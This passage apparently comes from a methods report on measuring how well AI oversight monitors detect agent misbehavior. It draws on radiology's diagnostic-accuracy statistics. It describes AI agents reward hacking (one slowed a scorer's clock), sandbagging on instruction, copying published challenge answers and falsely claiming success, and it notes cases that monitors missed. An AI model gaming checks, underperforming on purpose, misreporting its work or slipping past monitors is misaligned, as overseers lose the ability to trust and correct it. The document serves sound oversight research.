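Natural misbehavior has no such artificial setup, but it is scarce. At the 1.8% rate of severe overselling in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a researcher would have to screen about 5,600 sessions to find 100 cases. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own test records for agents that had found published answers to 40 cybersecurity challenges online. It identified three such solutions by GPT-5, one by o3 and none by any other model. A transcript that shows an agent fetching the answer leaves little doubt that it cheated, but a search like this finds only the kinds of cheating its designers thought to look for. Smith and colleagues add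 that motives can be even harder to establish in natural cases, because so many other explanations are possible.

### METR's MALT dataset

METR, an organization that evaluates AI agents, needed labeled transcripts to check its own monitors. It built MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), which contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks, from 21 models. METR combined natural and prompted misbehavior:

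| Kind of transcript | Number | Basis for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Natural misbehavior | 171 | Search, then manual review |
| Prompted misbehavior | 1,505 | Instruction to misbehave, then manual review |
| Benign, reviewed | 1,014 | Manual review |
| Presumed benign | 8,229 | No sign of misbehavior, no thorough check |

The natural cases include 103 instances of reward hacking, in which an agent gets around a task's constraints instead of doing the task as intended. METR found these by looking for anomalous scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and running some automated classification. All three methods are more likely to find cases that leave obvious signs, which an AI monitor may also pick up.

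METR found no severe natural cases of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), so it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag without revealing this in its code or answers. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, so METR had another model edit out the mentions, changing "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task", for example. The same model also edited the reasoning from unprompted runs, so that traces of editing would not reveal which runs were prompted. A check of a hundred transcripts found no incorrect edits. Even so, the reasoning in these cases states the intent to sabotage unusually openly, and METR says that the prompted examples are often obvious.

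METR tested its monitors only on the reviewed transcripts. It compared them at a false-alarm rate of 5%, about the most its staff could handle during an evaluation. The best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. Because there were only 103 cases of reward hacking, sampling error alone gives the 87% figure a range of about 79% to 92%. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitors made little difference for reward hacking, which usually shows in the code, but it made sandbagging, which may show only in the reasoning, harder to detect.

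Some of the missed cases were blatant. One agent, asked to speed up a program, made the scorer's clock run a thousand times too slowly. A monitor based on o4-mini gave the transcript a suspicion score of 0 and praised its "valid algorithmic optimizations". METR considers good performance on MALT neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real-world risks.

### Easy cases and clean controls

Spectrum bias arises when test cases are easier or harder than the cases an overseer meets in practice. Suppose an overseer catches 95% of blatant misbehavior and 40% of subtle misbehavior. Its hit rate would be about 90% on a test set where nine-tenths of the misbehavior is blatant, but about 57% in practice if only three-tenths is blatant.

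Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, explain that studies which recruit patients and healthy people separately tend to enroll "the sickest of the sick" and the "healthiest of the healthy", which inflates both sensitivity and specificity. In a review of 184 studies, this design overstated diagnostic performance about threefold. Dropping ambiguous results also makes a test look more accurate than it is. In pooled studies of heart CT scans, counting unreadable results against the test gave an AUC of 0.93, while other ways of handling them gave 0.96 to 0.99.

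Researchers sometimes have to recruit people with and without a condition separately. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, had to do so in a study of school hearing tests because so few children had the condition. AI researchers face the same problem when misbehavior is rare. The best they can do is include subtle cases and report the results for those cases separately.

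*Terminal Wrench* (2026) shows how much a hit rate can depend on the clues in a test case. GPT-5.4 judged transcripts of agents that had exploited loopholes in computing tasks. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 82% of the exploits when it could see the agents' reasoning and commentary, but 44% when it saw only actions and their results. The AUC fell much less, from 0.97 to 0.92. In another version of the transcripts, the researchers rewrote the reasoning to remove any mention of hacking. Detection then fell most for exploits that closely resembled legitimate work, such as an algorithm simpler than the task required.

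The choice of dataset can affect measured accuracy as much as the choice of overseer. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models as detectors of reward hacking on several public datasets. The four strongest models with complete results had hit rates 25 to 28 percentage points lower on MALT and TRACE, which contain long transcripts of tool use, than on the other datasets. The cause is uncertain because the datasets also differ in their tasks, labels and ways of eliciting misbehavior. Combining datasets can hide such gaps, because a detector may score well by distinguishing obvious hacks in one dataset from obviously clean work in another.

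People and AI models also find different cases hard. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), the paper that introduced TRACE, found that models were much worse at detecting hacks that depended on the meaning of the task than those visible in the form of the code. People did well on both. A researcher who selects "hard" cases by testing them on a model may therefore get cases that are not especially hard for people.

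The acceptable cases need as much care as the misaligned ones. In METR's main test, the monitor only had to tell reward hacking or sandbagging from entirely benign work, which is easier than the job in practice because honest agents often do things that look suspicious. The rubrics in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* distinguish an agent that repairs a failing test, for instance by adding a required field to the test data, from one that games it by deleting the check that failed. Similarly, an agent that skips a safety check may have the user's informed permission. A test set should include both versions, because an overseer could catch all the gaming by flagging every edited test, without being able to tell gaming from honest repair. But a set whose acceptable cases all look suspicious would exaggerate the false alarm rate, so researchers should also include ordinary ones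 and report results for the two groups separately.

### Cases that nobody checks

Verification bias arises when the overseer's verdict affects whether anyone establishes the truth. In the earlier example, the reviewer flagged 14 of 20 misleading reports and 98 of 980 honest ones. If the company investigates only the 112 flagged reports, it finds 14 misleading reports and no misses, so the hit rate appears to be 100%. Every honest report it checks is a false alarm, so the false-alarm rate also appears to be 100%. Pavlou and colleagues describe the same pattern in medicine, where checking only positive results makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low.

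The company can correct for this by checking a random sample of the unflagged transcripts and scaling up the result. If it checks a tenth of them, each miss it finds counts as ten. But with six misses among 888 unflagged transcripts, the sample would contain none of them about 53% of the time, and the hit rate would appear to be 100%. If the sample contained one, the estimated hit rate would be 14 out of 24, or 58%. The estimated number of misses is unbiased, but the method needs large samples when misbehavior is rare. Planting cases in the stream avoids this problem for those cases, because the tester already knows their true answers.

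A broad first search also reduces the number of missed cases, though it cannot show that none remain. CAISI began with deliberately "overzealous" AI reviewers, which flagged any internet search, for example, and then had people remove the false alarms.

Rechecking only the cases where the overseer and the reference standard disagree saves time, but *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* reports that it gives biased estimates. A recheck either leaves a disagreement in place or turns it into an agreement, so the overseer's apparent accuracy can rise but not fall. Cases where both give the same wrong answer are never rechecked, so they still count as correct.

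### When the reference standard is wrong

Small labeling errors can badly distort measured accuracy when misbehavior is rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 cases (2%) are misaligned. The reference standard correctly labels all 200 but also mislabels 1% of the 9,800 acceptable cases as misaligned. An overseer has a true hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and its errors are independent of those in the labels.

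| | Truly misaligned | Wrongly marked misaligned | All marked misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 200 | 98 | 298 |
| Overseer flags | 160 | about 5 | about 165 |

About a third of the cases labeled misaligned are acceptable. The overseer correctly ignores most of these, but each one it ignores counts as a miss, so its apparent hit rate is 165 out of 298, or 55%. A perfect overseer would score only 67%. If half of the 10,000 cases were misaligned, the same 1% labeling error would have little effect on the score, and this overseer would score 79%.

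Correlated errors can have the opposite effect. If the overseer made the same 98 mistakes as the labelers, its apparent hit rate would be 87%. This could easily happen when the labeler and the overseer are similar AI models.

A reference standard can also miss misaligned cases, and an overseer that correctly flags them then appears to raise false alarms. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study that compared chest CT with a single PCR test for COVID-19. CT's measured specificity was only 25%, but PCR can miss early infections, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct.

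MALT illustrates the same risk. METR estimates that 6% of the labels in its presumed-benign part are wrong, which is about 490 transcripts, nearly three times the number of natural misaligned ones. Suppose a monitor flags 5% of the truly benign transcripts and 87% of the mislabeled ones. Its false-alarm rate on this part would appear to be about 10%. METR avoided the problem by reporting results only from the reviewed part.

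If investigators know how often the reference standard errs, they can correct for its errors. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* describes three simple algebraic methods for doing this, all of which assume independent errors. In the example above, an analyst who knew the 1% error rate could recover the true hit rate of 80%. But assuming an error rate of 0.5% would give a hit rate of 65%, and assuming 1.5% would give an impossible 105%. When misbehavior is this rare, improving the labels usually helps more than correcting for their errors.

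### Expert panels and latent-class models

When a panel of experts sets the reference standard, its members may vote independently, discuss their disagreements, or have another expert settle them (adjudication). *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* warns that strong personalities can dominate a discussion, and that experts who know the result of the test under study may let it influence them. The test then helps define the truth it is scored against, an error called incorporation bias. Experts judging whether an AI misbehaved should therefore vote before discussing the case, and should not see the overseer's verdict.

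Having several labelers vote reduces errors less than one might expect. If three labelers are each right 90% of the time and err independently, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, which is still higher than the 1% error rate shown above to be so harmful. If all three had to agree before a case was marked as misaligned, only 0.1% of acceptable cases would be wrongly marked, but 27% of misaligned cases would be missed. Investigators could examine split votes more closely, but excluding them from the results would make the test too easy.

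High agreement among labelers does not prove that their labels are correct. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three people labeled 2,264 actions by agents that operate computers, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.84, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But labelers can agree on a wrong label when they all believe the same false statement in a transcript.

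Latent-class models estimate judges' accuracy without treating any judge as correct. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated* explains that they treat the true status as two hidden classes, here misaligned and acceptable. The model estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement between judges. Three judges who answer yes or no can produce eight combinations. The shares of these combinations must add up to 100%, so only seven are independent, exactly enough to estimate seven unknowns: the prevalence, three hit rates and three false-alarm rates. Two judges give only three independent shares, too few to estimate five unknowns.

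The simplest version of the model assumes that the judges err independently among cases with the same true status. Three AI judges with similar training probably do not, and their shared errors would be counted as correct answers. Three judges provide just enough data to fit the model, leaving none to test the assumption. Four judges would provide 15 numbers for nine unknowns, which allows a partial check. Even then, the model's hidden class is whatever best explains the judges' agreement, so someone still has to show that it corresponds to misalignment.

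### What counts as one case, and as deception

An overseer can judge a message, a step or a whole session, and the choice changes the scores. If an overseer wrongly flags 1% of acceptable steps and its errors are independent, it has about a 39% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a session of 50 acceptable steps. A false-alarm rate that seems low for steps may therefore be too high for sessions. A session can also look harmful even when each step looks harmless, and METR notes that detecting sandbagging may require comparing an agent's performance across several tasks.

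Labelers also need rules for misbehavior that the agent later corrects and for attempts that fail. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* judges each session by its worst moment, so a false claim counts even if the agent later corrects it. In MALT, an attempt at misbehavior counts whether or not it succeeds.

The hardest distinction to draw is between deception and honest error. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic puzzles with checkable answers. Across 20 repeats of the same training, the models falsely claimed success in between 9% and 28% of failed attempts. In other failures, they admitted failing or said nothing. The researchers could not tell whether a silent model had missed its error or had noticed it and not reported it.

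The overselling rubric mostly avoids the question of intent by having reviewers check whether the agent had any basis for its claim. An agent that misreads a test summary has made a mistake, while one that reports a result with no source anywhere in the transcript has fabricated it. Reviewers can tell these apart without knowing what the model believed. To support a stronger claim of strategic deception, Smith and colleagues recommend putting the model in closely related situations and seeing how its behavior changes. Researchers who have not done this should label the claim as false without attributing a motive.

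### Credit for finding the actual problem

An overseer may flag a misaligned session for the wrong reason, such as a harmless command, and still be credited with a detection. Similarly, in the radiology study *Finding cancer in mammograms*, readers saw some images for a quarter of a second. When they correctly detected a mass in a dense breast, they could locate it only about 20% of the time, even with a generous margin for error, compared with 9% by chance.

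Many tests of AI overseers, such as *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), measure whether monitors detect misbehavior but not whether they can locate it. Scoring location requires test cases in which the location is already recorded. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), the model that writes each transcript also lists the messages that contain the misbehavior. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Li, Jin and colleagues built a benchmark for locating misbehavior, called HackBench, and found that current AI research agents cannot locate hacks well enough.

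Radiologists have several methods for scoring location. Suppose an overseer reads four misaligned sessions, each with one problem, and five acceptable ones. It marks suspicious steps and rates each from 0 to 100:

| Session | Rating of the actual problem | Rating of a harmless step |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned 1 | 90 | none |
| Misaligned 2 | 70 | none |
| Misaligned 3 | 40 | none |
| Misaligned 4 | none | 85 |
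| Acceptable 1 | | 80 |
| Acceptable 2 | | 50 |
| Acceptable 3, 4 and 5 | | none |

If ratings of 60 or more count as flags, an ordinary ROC analysis gives three hits out of four. One of these is the fourth session, which the overseer flagged without finding the actual problem. Localization ROC (LROC) counts a hit only if the overseer also points to the right place, so it gives two out of four. The false-alarm rate is one in five in both analyses.

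In LROC, the overseer usually marks one location per case. Free-response ROC (FROC) allows any number of marks, which suits long transcripts with several problems. As *Extracolonic Findings* explains, the vertical axis of the FROC curve is the share of problems the reader finds, and the horizontal axis is the average number of false marks per case. With a cutoff of 60, the overseer finds half of the problems and makes two false marks in nine sessions, or 0.22 per session. The horizontal axis has no upper limit, so the area under the curve has no natural maximum.

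The alternative FROC (AFROC) curve solves this by using the share of acceptable sessions with at least one false mark. *A Unified Inference Method for FROC-type Curves and Related Summary Indices* (Sun, Liu and Zhou, 2025) gives a formula for the area under the curve that amounts to scoring every pair of one problem and one acceptable session. If the overseer found the problem, the pair earns one point when the problem's rating is higher than that of every false mark in the session, or when the session has no marks. If the overseer missed the problem, the pair earns half a point when the session has no marks and nothing otherwise. The overseer above scores 13.5 out of 20, or 0.68. Its ordinary AUC, which uses the highest rating in each session regardless of location, is 0.85.

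Researchers must decide in advance how closely an overseer's mark has to match the problem's true location. The neck CT study required an overlap score of at least 0.5. This score is twice the size of the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. If a problem covers messages 40 to 43 and an overseer marks messages 42 to 47, the score is 0.4, which fails. A more lenient rule may be fairer for transcripts, because a reviewer who starts reading at message 42 would probably find the problem anyway.

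An overseer can identify the right location but give the wrong explanation. CAISI asks each of its three AI reviewers for message numbers, a justification and a confidence rating, so a person can check the reasoning. Explanations matter most for omissions, such as a test the agent never ran. The missing test has no location in the transcript, so the reference standard has to mark the message where the agent claimed to have run it.

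## Designing and analyzing a study with many overseers and many cases

A company that tests five reviewers on a set of transcripts usually wants to know how well its reviewers will do in the future, when the transcripts will be new and some of the reviewers may be too. The result therefore has to generalize to overseers and cases outside the study. How well it generalizes depends on the number of overseers and the number of cases, either of which can be small even when the total number of verdicts is large.

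Suppose five overseers judge the same 20 misaligned transcripts and catch 70% of them on average. If the 100 verdicts were independent, the standard error of the hit rate would be √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 percentage points, and the 95% interval would run from about 61% to 79%. But a subtle transcript is hard for every overseer, so the verdicts are not independent. If the five overseers always gave the same verdict, the study would have only 20 independent results, with a standard error of 10 points and an interval from 50% to 90%. Real overseers agree only some of the time, so the right interval for these five lies between the two. An interval meant to cover other overseers must be wider still, because the next five may be better or worse.

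Dendumrongsup, Plumb and colleagues (2014), in *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, describe how results cluster by case and by reader. Readers miss small lesions more often than large ones, and experienced readers do better across the whole set. Accounting for this clustering can widen an interval considerably. In the sabotage study by Shenoy and colleagues, the interval for the AUC ran from 0.37 to 0.77. A standard formula that treats the 104 audits as independent would have given about 0.48 to 0.70, little more than half as wide.

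Some studies need to generalize only to new cases or only to new readers, and *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) describes an analysis for each. A fixed-reader analysis supports conclusions about new cases judged by the same readers, which may be enough for a company with a permanent team of three reviewers. A fixed-case analysis supports conclusions about new readers judging the same cases. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for conclusions about both new readers and new cases, and a fixed-reader analysis for studies with fewer. They also complain that researchers too often fail to state which kind of conclusion they are drawing.

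### The Obuchowski-Rockette model

Most reader studies compare two or more conditions, such as two kinds of scan. In a study of oversight, the conditions might be transcripts with and without the agent's reasoning. Each overseer has one AUC in each condition, and Obuchowski and Rockette proposed in 1995 to model these AUCs as a sum of five terms:

AUC*ᵢⱼ* = *μ* + *τᵢ* + *Rⱼ* + (*τR*)*ᵢⱼ* + *εᵢⱼ*

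| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *μ* | The average AUC over all conditions and overseers |
| *τᵢ* (condition) | How far condition *i* raises or lowers the average |
| *Rⱼ* (reader) | How much better or worse overseer *j* is than the average overseer |
| (*τR*)*ᵢⱼ* (interaction) | How much more condition *i* helps overseer *j* than it helps others |
| *εᵢⱼ* (error) | The effect of the particular cases in the study and of the overseer's own inconsistency |

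The condition effects are fixed because the investigators chose those conditions and want to compare them. The overseer and interaction effects are random draws from normal distributions with mean zero, because the overseers represent a larger group of similar overseers.

The error term is what distinguishes this model from an ordinary analysis of variance, which assumes that errors are independent. If a test set happens to contain unusually subtle sabotage, every overseer's AUC will come out low together. The model describes this with three covariances, which measure how strongly pairs of errors move together:

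- Cov1 applies to one overseer's errors in two different conditions.
- Cov2 applies to two overseers' errors in the same condition.
- Cov3 applies to two overseers' errors in two different conditions.

Cov1 and Cov2 should each be at least as large as Cov3, since the errors they describe have more in common, and none of the three should be negative. Hillis and Schartz give values from a study by Carolyn Van Dyke in which five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of MRI display. The error variance was 0.00080. The correlation between errors was 0.43 for the same reader in different conditions, 0.43 for different readers in the same condition, and 0.30 when both differed. Radiologists working independently had correlated errors because they saw the same 114 patients.

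The error comes from the choice of cases and from variation within a reader, who may rate the same image differently on another day. To separate these sources, investigators need readers to judge the same cases twice under the same condition. Hillis, Smith and Chen (2022), in *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, note that this is uncommon in radiology because of the cost. Repeating judgments is inexpensive with AI overseers.

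### Why more overseers cannot make up for too few cases

In a study where *J* overseers all judge the same cases, the model gives the variance of their mean AUC in one condition:

Variance = (reader variance + interaction variance)/*J* + [error variance + (*J* − 1) × Cov2]/*J*

Suppose the reader and interaction variances add up to 0.002, the error variance is 0.003 and Cov2 is 0.0015. With five overseers, the reader and interaction variances contribute 0.0004 to the total variance, and the error variance and Cov2 together contribute 0.0018. The total is 0.0022, so the standard error is √0.0022, or about 0.047. An analyst who ignored both the differences between overseers and the shared cases would calculate a standard error of √(0.003/5), or about 0.024, and report an interval about half as wide as it should be.

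As *J* grows, the first part shrinks toward zero, but the second shrinks only toward Cov2. The table also shows the effect of doubling the number of cases, which roughly halves the error variance and Cov2.

| Overseers | Standard error | Standard error with twice the cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.071 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.036 |
| 20 | 0.041 | 0.030 |
| Unlimited | 0.039 | 0.027 |

Going from 5 overseers to 20 quadruples the work and reduces the standard error by about an eighth. Doubling the cases for the original five overseers takes half as much work and reduces the standard error more than adding any number of overseers to the original cases would. Even with unlimited cases, though, five overseers could not bring the standard error below √(0.002/5), or 0.02.

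### Who judges which cases

Investigators can have every overseer judge every case (a fully crossed study) or give each group of overseers its own cases (a split-plot study). With random assignment, each case goes to some randomly chosen overseers, so any two overseers may have a few cases in common. Here is how six overseers could share 120 cases, if the variances above hold for a set of that size:

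| Design | Cases 1–40 | Cases 41–80 | Cases 81–120 | Readings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully crossed | All six | All six | All six | 720 | 0.046 |
| Split-plot | Overseers 1 and 2 | Overseers 3 and 4 | Overseers 5 and 6 | 240 | 0.051 |
| Random assignment | Any two for each case | Any two for each case | Any two for each case | 240 | about 0.051 |

The split-plot design needs a third as many readings as the crossed design and loses only a tenth of the precision, because the crossed design's extra opinions on each case are largely redundant. If auditors spent 90 minutes on each case, the time allowed in the sabotage study, the crossed design would take 1,080 hours and the others 360. Investigators who can collect 720 readings would do better to give each pair of overseers its own 120 cases, which requires 360 cases in total but lowers the standard error to 0.033.

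Radiology studies usually use a fully crossed design, which Dendumrongsup and colleagues found in 47 of 51 studies. This suits radiology, where a reader can interpret an image in minutes but confirming the patient's true condition may take a biopsy or years of follow-up. Hillis and Schartz confirm that the crossed design is the most efficient for a given number of readers and cases. In AI oversight, cases are often easier to produce than to review, because researchers can plant flaws in bulk but auditors need an hour or more for each transcript. Split-plot and random designs therefore deserve more use in AI oversight than they get in radiology.

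Giving overseers different cases makes them hard to compare, since one may have had an easier set. Each overseer also needs enough misaligned cases for a meaningful AUC, and two out of 40 would be too few. Cases must also be assigned at random. If the most experienced auditors receive the hardest transcripts, the study cannot separate their skill from the difficulty of their cases.

*A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software* divided 480 prostate MRI cases among 16 readers, giving each a separate set of 30. Wen and Gallas (2023), in *Expanding to Arbitrary Study Designs*, explain that full crossing, in which every reader reads every case, is often impractical when a task is slow or the work is spread over several sites. Both conditions are likely in transcript review.

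### Random order, blinding and washout

Overseers learn as they go, grow tired, and change their thresholds. If everyone judged the cases in the same order, the last cases would seem harder than they are. Each overseer should therefore have a separate random order, so that these effects average out over the cases. In the review by Dendumrongsup and colleagues, 31 of the 51 studies randomized the order between readings, 6 kept it unchanged, and 14 were unclear.

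Blinding overseers to the correct answers and the prevalence of misalignment takes more care with transcripts than with X-rays, because a file name, a date or an oddly clean folder might show that a researcher built the case. Overseers who learn the correct answer after each case, as the auditors in the sabotage study did, can also work out roughly how common misalignment is.

Radiologists call the gap between a reader's two readings of the same case a washout period. Dendumrongsup and colleagues found gaps from three hours to two months, with a median of four weeks, while a third of the studies had no gap. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025) found gaps from one week to six months in more recent work. *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* is an unusually close precedent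 for transcript review because its six radiologists worked from 500 written brain MRI reports instead of images. They practiced on ten extra cases, then read the reports twice in random order, six weeks apart.

A one-month washout may be too short when human auditors judge the same case in more than one condition. A radiologist who reads hundreds of similar images a week will probably forget most of them, but an auditor who spent 90 minutes finding a planted bug may well recognize it a year later. It is safer to use different auditors in each condition, or to give the same auditor different cases of matched difficulty. An AI overseer needs no washout if it judges each case in a fresh session, but if one prompt contains many transcripts, earlier cases can influence later verdicts.

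### Estimating the variances

Each overseer produces only one AUC per condition, so investigators have to work out from the ratings how much that AUC would have varied with other cases. One way is the jackknife, which recalculates the AUC with each case left out in turn. Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz built a complete method on it in 1992. For each overseer, condition and case, they calculate a pseudovalue:

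Pseudovalue = *N* × (AUC with all *N* cases) − (*N* − 1) × (AUC without this case)

The overseer described earlier, who rated four misaligned and six acceptable cases, had an AUC of 0.77. Without the misaligned case rated 95, the AUC would be 0.69, so the pseudovalue for that case is 10 × 0.771 − 9 × 0.694, or 1.46. Without the misaligned case rated 30, the AUC would be 0.86, so its pseudovalue is −0.04. The pseudovalue is high for a case the overseer judged well and low for one judged badly, and the average over all ten cases equals the original AUC. An analysis of variance treats the pseudovalues as ordinary data, with condition, overseer and case as factors.

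According to Hillis and Schartz, the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz method gives the same results as the Obuchowski-Rockette method when the latter also uses the jackknife to estimate its error variance and covariances. But the Obuchowski-Rockette method can use other estimation methods, such as the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the cases at random. Statisticians have also extended the Obuchowski-Rockette method to split-plot studies, while the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz method exists only for fully crossed ones.

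Brandon Gallas took a different approach, based on the fact that an AUC is a U-statistic, here an average score over pairs of one misaligned and one acceptable case. When the AUC is also averaged over overseers, each score belongs to a triple of an overseer, a misaligned case and an acceptable case. Two triples can share any combination of these three, or none, which makes eight possibilities. The method estimates how strongly scores are correlated for each possibility and weights the estimates by how often each possibility occurs in the study. Readings that never took place are left out of the sums, so the method also works with random assignment.

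The Gallas test for comparing two AUCs can fail in small studies of similar conditions. Hillis (2023), in *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, points out that its test statistic equals the Obuchowski-Rockette one without the rule that Cov2 must be at least as large as Cov3, so the estimated variance can be negative, which leaves the test undefined. In simulations of two identical conditions, this happened in about 10% of samples with three readers and 25 cases of each kind, and in 0.3% with ten readers and 50 of each. The ordinary Obuchowski-Rockette method cannot produce a negative variance, and it wrongly found a difference in 4% to 6% of samples, close to the intended 5%.

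The Obuchowski-Rockette method is therefore the better default for fully crossed and balanced split-plot studies, especially those with few overseers. It also works with other measures of accuracy, such as the partial AUC or a score for locating the problem. The Gallas method is better when cases are assigned irregularly. The Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz method is still a reasonable choice for a fully crossed study, and many older publications use it.

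Some questions are about agreement instead of accuracy, such as how far apart two overseers' suspicion scores for the same transcript tend to be. Wen and Gallas show how to estimate this from incomplete designs. They warn that Type III sums of squares, a common way of dividing up the variation, gave unreliable estimates with such data.

### Why ratings from different overseers should not be pooled

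All of these methods calculate an AUC within each overseer before averaging. It may seem simpler to put everyone's ratings in one list and calculate a single AUC, but this can give badly wrong answers because people use rating scales differently. Suppose two overseers each rate two acceptable and two misaligned cases:

| | Acceptable cases | Misaligned cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer 1 | 10, 20 | 30, 40 | 1.0 |
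| Overseer 2 | 60, 70 | 80, 90 | 1.0 |
| Pooled | 10, 20, 60, 70 | 30, 40, 80, 90 | 0.75 |

Each overseer rates every misaligned case above every acceptable one. When the ratings are pooled, however, Overseer 1's ratings of 30 and 40 for misaligned cases fall below Overseer 2's ratings of 60 and 70 for acceptable ones, so 4 of the 16 comparisons count as errors.

Pooling ratings can also make overseers look skilled when they are not. Suppose one overseer rates every case 80 and another rates every case 20, so neither distinguishes misaligned cases from acceptable ones. If the first happened to receive eight misaligned and two acceptable cases and the second received the reverse, the pooled AUC would be 0.80. Random assignment makes this error a particular risk when each overseer judges only a few cases, because chance imbalances are then common. Comparing only cases judged by the same overseer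 avoids this error, as does a statistical model with a separate baseline for each overseer.

### Averaging yes/no verdicts

If overseers give only verdicts, each has one hit rate and one false-alarm rate. Averaging these rates across overseers understates the group's accuracy whenever its members have different thresholds. Suppose two overseers both have a *d′* of 2. One flags readily, catching 98% of misaligned cases but also flagging 50% of acceptable ones. The other flags rarely, with rates of 50% and 2%. Their average hit rate is 74% and their average false-alarm rate is 26%, which together give a *d′* of only 1.3. At a threshold that produced 26% false alarms, either overseer would catch 91% of misaligned cases.

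The averaged point falls short because it lies on a straight line between two points on the same ROC curve, and a curve of this shape runs above that line. Fitting a summary ROC curve through the overseers' points solves the problem. The method comes from meta-analysis, where researchers use it to combine studies of one medical test. The analyst enters each overseer's hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections into a model that estimates hit rate and false-alarm rate together and accounts for the tendency of overseers with more hits to have more false alarms. Most versions also include random effects for real differences between overseers. The area under the fitted curve summarizes the group's ability.

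Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, show that how human results are summarized can reverse a study's conclusion. They reanalyzed well-known comparisons of doctors and AI models, mostly by reading each doctor's results off the published graphs. In one, 22 dermatologists had judged whether skin lesions needed a biopsy, and their average point fell below the AI model's ROC curve. Only 4 of the 22 were worse than that average point, and the area under the dermatologists' summary ROC curve was 0.97, compared with 0.94 for the model. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer report that at least 70% of publications in this literature comparing people with AI models use simple averaging. Comparing an AI monitor's full ROC curve with an average of human verdicts would underrate the humans in the same way.

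A reanalysis of a pneumonia study shows how ignoring variation between readers can lead researchers to overstate the evidence for a difference. The original researchers reported that their AI model significantly outperformed four radiologists. In the reanalysis, the radiologists' summary AUC was 0.73, with an interval from 0.66 to 0.83, and the model's AUC of 0.77 is well inside that interval.

If all the overseers have similar thresholds, their points sit close together and the rest of the summary curve is guesswork. The usual models also treat each overseer's counts as if they came from a separate study with separate cases. In a fully crossed study the overseers share their cases, so these models leave out the covariance that sets the floor in the table above. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer say that the intervals account for both readers and cases, but their interval of 0.96 to 0.98 for the dermatologists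 is probably too narrow because of this omission. Repeating the whole fit on resampled overseers and resampled cases would give a more accurate interval, and collecting ratings alongside verdicts would reduce the need for a summary curve.

### How many overseers and cases a study needs

A sample-size calculation starts with the smallest difference that would matter in practice. It then finds a number of overseers and cases with a good chance, usually 80%, of detecting that difference. For two conditions in a fully crossed study, the variance of the difference in mean AUC is:

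Variance = (2/*J*) × [interaction variance + error variance − Cov1 + (*J* − 1) × (Cov2 − Cov3)]

The reader variance has disappeared because each overseer works in both conditions, so general ability cancels out.

Hillis and Schartz work through an example for a researcher without pilot data. The aim is to detect an AUC difference of 0.06 when the average AUC is about 0.85 and half the cases are positive. The error variance comes from a formula by Obuchowski:

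Error variance = 0.0099 × *e*^(−*a*²/2) × [(5*a*² + 8) + (*a*² + 8)/*R*] / *n*

Here *n* is the number of misaligned cases, *R* is the number of acceptable cases for each misaligned one, and *a* is √2 × *z*(AUC). With 100 cases of each kind, the result is 0.00098. The researcher expects the benefit of one condition over the other to vary little between readers, so they set the interaction variance at 0.0001. For Cov1, the researcher uses a cautious correlation of 0.35, the lowest in a group of earlier studies. Because the two conditions are similar, the researcher assumes that the correlations for Cov2 and Cov3 differ by at most 0.05, and uses 0.05 as the difference.

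With these values, a study with six readers needs 172 cases to have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.06. The error variance for 172 cases is about 0.00114, which makes the standard error of the difference 0.019, so a true difference of 0.06 is 3.1 standard errors. With so few readers, a result has to reach about 2.2 standard errors to be significant.

Obuchowski's formula also shows why researchers enrich their test sets with misaligned cases. If only 10 of the 200 cases were misaligned, the error variance would be 0.0065 instead of 0.00098, almost seven times as large. Adding acceptable cases would hardly reduce the variance, because the small number of misaligned cases limits the precision.

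Pilot data give better estimates than guesses do. From the aorta study, Hillis and Schartz calculated what a similar study would need to detect an AUC difference of 0.05:

| Readers | Cases | Readings per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | more than 2,000 | more than 6,000 |
| 5 | 213 | 1,065 |
| 6 | 170 | 1,020 |
| 8 | 134 | 1,072 |

The total work is nearly the same for any number of readers from five to eight, so the choice depends on whether readers or cases are harder to find. A study with three readers is practically impossible, because so few people give almost no information about how readers vary. A study with five readers needs 213 cases, but 126 would be enough if the conclusions only had to hold for those same five readers.

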